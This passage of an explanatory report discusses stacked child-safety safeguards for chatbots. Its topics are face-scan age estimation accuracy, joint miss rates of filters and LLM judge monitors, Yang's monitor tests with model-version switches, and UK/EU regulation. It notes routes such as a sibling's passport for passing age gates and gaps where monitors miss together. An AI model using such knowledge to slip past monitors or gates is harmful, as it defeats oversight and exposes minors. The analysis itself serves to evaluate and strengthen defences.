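Those adults can leave the teen version only by proving their age. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the selfie or identity document within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age prediction but never the image. Adults who don't verify their age can keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections on. Some users TechRadar quotes still objected, and one threatened to cancel rather than send a selfie. Deleting the images limits the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, because Persona can hold them for up to a week and users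 have to trust that it then deletes them.

### How accurate face scans are

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing evaluation of software that estimates age from a face. In its 2014 study, the best algorithm was wrong by an average of 4.3 years. By February 2026, the lowest average error for South Asian women was 2.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

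An average error of 2.5 years is still too large to tell 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds. If the errors were normally distributed with no bias, a scan would estimate about 37% of people on their seventeenth birthday to be 18 or older. Many shops handle a similar problem by asking for proof of age from anyone who looks under 25. With that threshold, the scan would pass only about 0.5% of people on their seventeenth birthday, but about 94% of people on their twentieth birthday would need further proof.

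NIST tests this rule under the name Challenge 25. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) count a false positive when an algorithm estimates that someone aged 14 to 17 is over 25, which means an age gate misses a minor. Biometric Update reported that false positive rates in the first round, in 2024, ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% on photographs from immigration applications. By 15 May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

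The same update reports how often one algorithm wrongly places people below the age threshold. These false-negative rates were 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men, the lowest and second-lowest in the evaluation so far. The article doesn't give the ages or the threshold used, and the 1.7% comes from a different algorithm, so an operator can't simply combine the figures. One overall rate can also hide which group the errors affect more, in this case men.

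NIST uses photographs from visa offices, police stations, immigration interviews and border crossings. A teenager at home can choose the lighting, wear make-up or have an older sibling take the scan, so the miss rate in a chatbot could be much higher. NIST's figures also cover face scans alone, so they don't show how often a face scan and a model of account behaviour both mistake the same teenager for an adult.

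That matters when users can take the scan to appeal the gate's decision, because minors can appeal too. Suppose a fifth of the minors the image app identifies try the scan, and it passes 2% of those who try. Only 0.36% of all minors would reach the adult version this way, but in the original stack they would add about 0.0014 to the probability of harm. That is three times as much as all the identified minors contribute when there is no appeal. Repeated attempts would add more.

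An operator can avoid some of these drawbacks by making fewer protections depend on age. In the invented app, halving the age gate's misses leaves the probability of harm at 0.0205 and may require many adults to submit a selfie. Applying the stricter sharing default to everyone leaves the probability at 0.0030 and requires no selfies, though adults would need an extra step to share harmless pictures.

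## Checking an estimate and keeping it current

Suppose the operator of the invented image app tells an insurer that only one harmful request in 3,000 gets past its four layers. The operator multiplied the overall miss rates of the age gate, protective mode, filter and sharing control to get this figure. The real rate is about one in 25. A reviewer can't detect the error from the number alone, so they have to ask how the operator calculated it.

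### Eight questions for whoever produced the figure

The order matters, because an interval or a version number means little until the reviewer knows what the operator counted.

1. Which harm? "Unsafe content" is a bad answer. A stack can stop nearly all swearing and still let through most fake pictures of classmates, and the average would look fine. The operator should name one event that either happens or doesn't.
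2. Which users? A figure for "teen accounts" leaves out every minor whom the age gate took for an adult. In the image app, these are a tenth of minors and almost 99% of the harm.
3. Which unit? Multiplying a gate's miss rate per account by a filter's miss rate per request gives a number with no clear meaning. Even a sound rate per request can mislead someone who thinks in users. At one in 3,000, a teenager who makes 100 independent requests has about a 3% chance of getting at least one through.
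4. Which dependencies did the analyst draw? "The layers come from different vendors" doesn't answer this. The reviewer should ask for the diagram and look for any input that appears more than once.
5. How many joint misses did testers see, and in how many cases? The image app's operator would have to admit that nobody looked, and the reviewer could stop there. "None" is nearly as bad if the operator can't give the number of cases.
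6. Which interval? Three joint misses in 9,000 requests also come to one in 3,000, but the exact 95% interval runs from about one in 14,500 to one in 1,000. An insurer should care most about the upper end, which a bare "one in 3,000" leaves out.
7. Which opponent? "Our red team couldn't break it" tells a reviewer little without the team's skills, hours and number of attempts, and its success rate with the layers switched off.
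8. Which version? "The current one" will be wrong by the next release. The operator should give the model version, rules and settings of every layer, with the dates of the test.

Common Sense Media's assessment of Grok doesn't estimate a joint miss rate, but it answers several of these questions well. It specifies the test accounts and the kind of opponent, and dates its results to 16 January 2026.

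Shared inputs can be hard to spot when an age gate offers several checks. In October 2026, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, backed four ways to establish that a social media user is at least 16 (*Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *UK social media ban*, lists them as matching a photo ID to a live image, checking a bank's records, using a digital ID service and scanning the user's face. Ofcom suggests backing up the face scan with a second method. Stanciuc adds that all four need some form of photo ID. A bank or digital ID service has to learn a customer's age from somewhere, but it is less clear why a face scan would need photo ID. If a fifteen-year-old can pass the ID check with an older sibling's passport, the same passport may also get them a digital ID. A platform that treated those two checks as independent would overestimate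 its protection.

A reviewer who can make only one request should ask for the raw table of verdicts, with a row for each case and a column for each layer, and recalculate the figure from it. Yang checked six headline statistics against an independent implementation and withdrew seven candidate conclusions during the analysis, which is good reason to be cautious about figures that nobody has rechecked.

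### When a layer sends a case to a person

In Yang's tests, GPT-5.5 asked for human review on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the other layers each asked on 2 to 17. The table shows how much the results depend on how an analyst scores those requests.

| Harmful actions missed by | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 8 | 55 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 6 | 31 |
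| GPT-5.5 and the rule layer | 2 | 10 |
| All four judges | 5 | 19 |
| All five layers | 2 | 2 |

An operator could therefore use the same verdicts to report that GPT-5.5 and Haiku both miss 1.1% of harmful actions, or that they both miss 5.5%. A reviewer who saw only one figure would have no reason to suspect that the other was possible.

Yang lists five conclusions as reversed when reviews count as misses instead of catches, although some only weakened. Counting reviews as catches made GPT-5.5 look better each time. It seemed to be by far the most accurate judge, but its lead over Opus shrinks from nine percentage points to one under the stricter count. Its misses seemed less correlated with the other judges' misses. As a fourth judge, it seemed to catch 21 actions that the three Claude judges had missed, but 8 of those catches were only requests for review. Pairs that mixed vendors seemed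 to have a clear advantage, which halves under the stricter count. Pairs with the rule layer significantly beat pairs of judges in 6 of 12 comparisons when reviews counted as catches, and in all 12 under the stricter count. Any of these changes could affect which layer an operator buys.

The number of misses depends on whether somebody reads the review requests, and Yang had no data on human reviewers. If nobody reads them and the action goes ahead, every request counts as a miss. If the product holds the action until somebody decides, even an unread request prevents the harm, but harmless actions are held up too. Most products probably fall between these two cases. If human reviewers stopped half of the 47 actions, GPT-5.5's miss rate would be about 5.6%.

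An operator who counts reviews as catches should therefore know how many requests arrive, how many the staff can read and what happens to the rest. Suppose a layer sends 5,000 requests a day to a team that can read 2,000. If the product releases the others after an hour, nobody reviews 60% of the requests counted as catches. The team is also a layer with its own miss rate, and reviewers who see a model's explanation may repeat its mistake. An operator without figures for the team should report both counts, as Yang recommends.

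### When the model changes without notice

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges, but an older version, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 12 of the 50, the switch followed a refusal that appeared in the transcript, and in 2 the transcript showed a sequence of versions. The other 36 switches appeared only in the log. Yang doesn't explain why the model switched.

The original plan was to keep only the verdicts from whichever model version answered most often. That would have left only 279 of the 560 harmful actions with verdicts from all five layers, so Yang used every batch and also reported each version separately. The main finding held for both versions, with the correlation between the rule layer's misses and the judge's close to zero (0.05 with Opus 5 and −0.07 with Opus 4.8).

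If the test and the live product both request a model by a general name, the provider may answer them with different versions, and the test results then won't apply to the product people use. Yang requested "deepseek-chat" from another provider, and the log shows that a model called DeepSeek V4 Flash answered all 1,638 calls, but an operator can't count on that consistency. The GPT-5.5 verdicts came without a record of which version answered, so nobody can find out whether the model changed partway through.

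A reviewer needs the judge model's version number, but it isn't enough on its own. Yang had two sets of verdicts labeled Claude Sonnet 4.6, collected with different instructions and batch sizes. In one, the judge missed 38 harmful actions and raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless ones. In the other, it missed 21 and raised 76 false alarms. The collection conditions could explain the difference, but so could a different model version, because the earlier set's label came from the operator's notes and may be wrong. A reviewer should also ask what instructions the judge received and how testers submitted the cases, and check that the live product matches both.

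### What should trigger a new estimate

Some changes affect one number in an estimate, and others make the whole diagram out of date.

| Change | Why the old estimate may be wrong | What to rerun first |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or version in any layer | Misses and false alarms can both shift | A fixed set of requests through every layer, old and new versions side by side |
| A new policy text or threshold | One omission can open the same gap in several layers | Requests close to the changed rule |
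| A new surface, such as a website or voice mode | Some layers may be absent or weaker there | The diagram, then the whole stack from sign-up onwards |
| A new sharing feature | More people may see each miss | The sharing control, with a new estimate of audience size |
| A new way to appeal the age gate's decision | More minors may receive adult settings | The gate, counted by account |

A product needs a separate estimate for each new surface, such as a website. Grok's app had an age prompt but its website didn't, so even a perfect estimate for the app would not have applied to the website.

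British law already has a similar trigger. Ofcom's *Protection of children duties under the Online Safety Act* tells covered services to keep their children's risk assessment up to date and to complete one before any significant change. Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) also calls on platforms to notify the regulator that they have assessed significant updates before deploying them. Neither page mentions a joint miss rate, but an operator would be sensible to update its estimate while preparing such an assessment. The rule has a gap, because an operator can't assess a supplier's model change in advance if it learns of the change from its own logs.

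Few teams can repeat thousands of tests for every weekly release, but they can run a smaller fixed set each time and compare the results request by request, which reveals more than comparing totals. Suppose a set of 1,000 requests had 10 joint misses before a release and 19 after it, with 12 new joint misses and 3 that disappeared. If the release made no difference, each of these 15 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, which is low enough to justify holding the release and investigating.

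Models can also change their verdicts when no new version has been released. When Yang had judges assess cases one at a time instead of in batches of ten, between 10% and about 16% of their verdicts changed. Testers should therefore run the old version twice to see how many joint misses appear or disappear between identical runs. They should also withhold part of the test set from the developers.

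### What to watch between estimates

Between full estimates, operators can usefully track joint misses on the fixed set, harms that users report after every layer has missed them, and each layer's daily miss rate. The daily rates are most useful when compared in pairs. Suppose an operator sets an alert for days when two filters both have miss rates in the worst 5% of their own daily results. If the filters were independent, the alert would trigger about once a year. Two alerts in a month would justify looking for something the filters share.

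User reports can confirm that joint misses happen, but a low number of reports is weak evidence that they are rare. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) gives an example from four adults-only dating services. Of the people who had passed the age check, fewer than 0.04% were later identified as under 18 through user reports and automated detection. Yet in December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds who use the internet visited at least one of the three dating apps with the widest reach, the same share as before the age-check duties took effect. The 12% figure comes from a panel of only 118 teenagers, and visiting an app doesn't prove that they got past the check. But average visiting times of one to four hours suggest that some did, and that the services rarely noticed.

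Ofcom also tried a check that needs no test accounts. Four social media services estimate age from users' behaviour, much as ChatGPT does. Ofcom asked how many users each service was treating as children and compared the answers with its own estimates of how many children use the service. If a service has a million child users and applies its child protections to 700,000 accounts, its age gate must be missing at least 30% of the children, and more if some of the 700,000 accounts belong to adults.

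Some services' figures for child users were consistently lower than Ofcom's estimates. Part of the difference may be because Ofcom included people who were not logged in, while the services mostly counted accounts. Ofcom still concluded that some services may have failed to detect a significant proportion of their child users. A reviewer could make the same comparison for a chatbot if there were a decent survey of how many teenagers use it.

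### Whether the law asks for joint effectiveness

The UK's Online Safety Act, as Ofcom summarises it, requires services that children are likely to use to have "highly effective" age assurance if they allow pornography or content about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to keep children from encountering it. Age assurance covers both checking and estimating a user's age. Ofcom judges a method by its technical accuracy in laboratory conditions, its robustness in actual use, its reliability and its fairness. An age gate that only asks for a date of birth fails this standard, so having a safeguard in place is not enough to comply.

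Ofcom describes something close to a safeguard stack. It says that age assurance, content moderation and the design of recommendation systems "work jointly" to reduce children's exposure to harm, and that each of them needs to be effective. Because this requirement applies to each layer separately, two filters could both meet it while missing exactly the same requests. Ofcom's summary of the legal duties contains no requirement to measure a joint miss rate.

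Ofcom's assessment of results considers the layers together. Before the duties took effect, 70% of surveyed children aged 11 to 17 recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, and afterwards 73% did. Ofcom concluded that age assurance, combined with other measures such as moderation, was not yet protecting children effectively on social media. It added that the evidence doesn't establish causes. Such surveys include joint failures whatever their origin, but they can't distinguish a child the age gate missed from a post moderators missed, and they rely on children's memories.

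In *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*, Griffiths (2026) reminds services that they can follow the regulator's codes or take alternative measures that meet the child-safety duties equally well. A measured joint miss rate would be good evidence for an alternative set of safeguards, although Griffiths doesn't ask for one.

Enforcement has mostly concerned safeguards that were missing or inadequate on their own. Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) reports an £80,000 fine for First Time Videos, which had failed to introduce highly effective age assurance for pornography. Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026) describes a £700,000 fine for the pornography provider Xgroovy on the same grounds. Proving that a site has no working age check is much easier than proving that two working safeguards fail together.

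Many chatbots fall outside these duties. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it doesn't search several websites or databases for its answers, and it can't generate pornography. The duties can also apply to one part of a product but not another. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, notes that in February 2026 Ofcom decided against investigating xAI over the standalone Grok app while continuing its investigation of X. A reviewer can't assume that a legal assessment of one part of a product applies to the rest.

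The government plans to extend the rules. In *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, Stephenson Harwood expects ministers to use new powers to bring more AI-generated content under the Act. Griffiths lists a planned ban on under-18s using chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content, and says some of the new child-protection measures are due from spring 2027. The ban would further increase reliance on the age gate.

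Lewis Silkin reports that the European Commission has designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the EU's Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks to minors and to users' mental wellbeing. Assessing each safeguard layer separately would give an incomplete picture of the risk to a minor, so these risk-based duties leave more room than a list of required safeguards would for estimating how often the layers fail together. Lewis Silkin doesn't mention such an estimate, and the first assessments will show whether companies choose to include one.

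### What companies publish about their layers

OpenAI's help page explains how age prediction works, but doesn't give the share of minors the model misses or the share of adults it wrongly restricts. The best public figure for missed minors, about 12%, came from a newspaper report.

Regulators see more than they publish. Ofcom used its legal powers to question 32 services about their age checks, but didn't name the services when discussing most of their answers. It published totals instead. For example, 19 of the 29 services that used face scans set the threshold above 18 to allow for error. Those totals describe the sample well but don't help anyone choose between two products.

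Some of the missing figures may not exist. Only six of the 32 services told Ofcom how many appeals against an age decision had succeeded. Many relied on tests by the age check's vendor or an independent certifier. Fewer could show systematic tests of how their own system performs in real use. The public can look up a named vendor's face-scan errors in NIST's evaluation, but only for official photographs.

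Companies sometimes have pass rates, which are easy to mistake for accuracy. Among the services Ofcom studied, checks through bank records classified 96% of users as adults and credit card checks classified 40%. This gap doesn't show that bank checks are more accurate, because different people may choose each method and many adults have no credit card. Measuring accuracy requires knowing some users' true ages.

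A company can publish how many requests its safeguards missed while keeping the requests themselves private. The missed requests could help people get past the safeguards, but the counts reveal much less. For two filters, a reader needs only four counts: the harmful test requests that both missed, those that each missed alone and those that both caught. With these, the test dates, the filter versions and a description of the requests, an outsider could calculate the joint miss rate and its interval without seeing the prompts. If a company won't publish this information, a regulator with powers like Ofcom's could ask for it in the next information notice.
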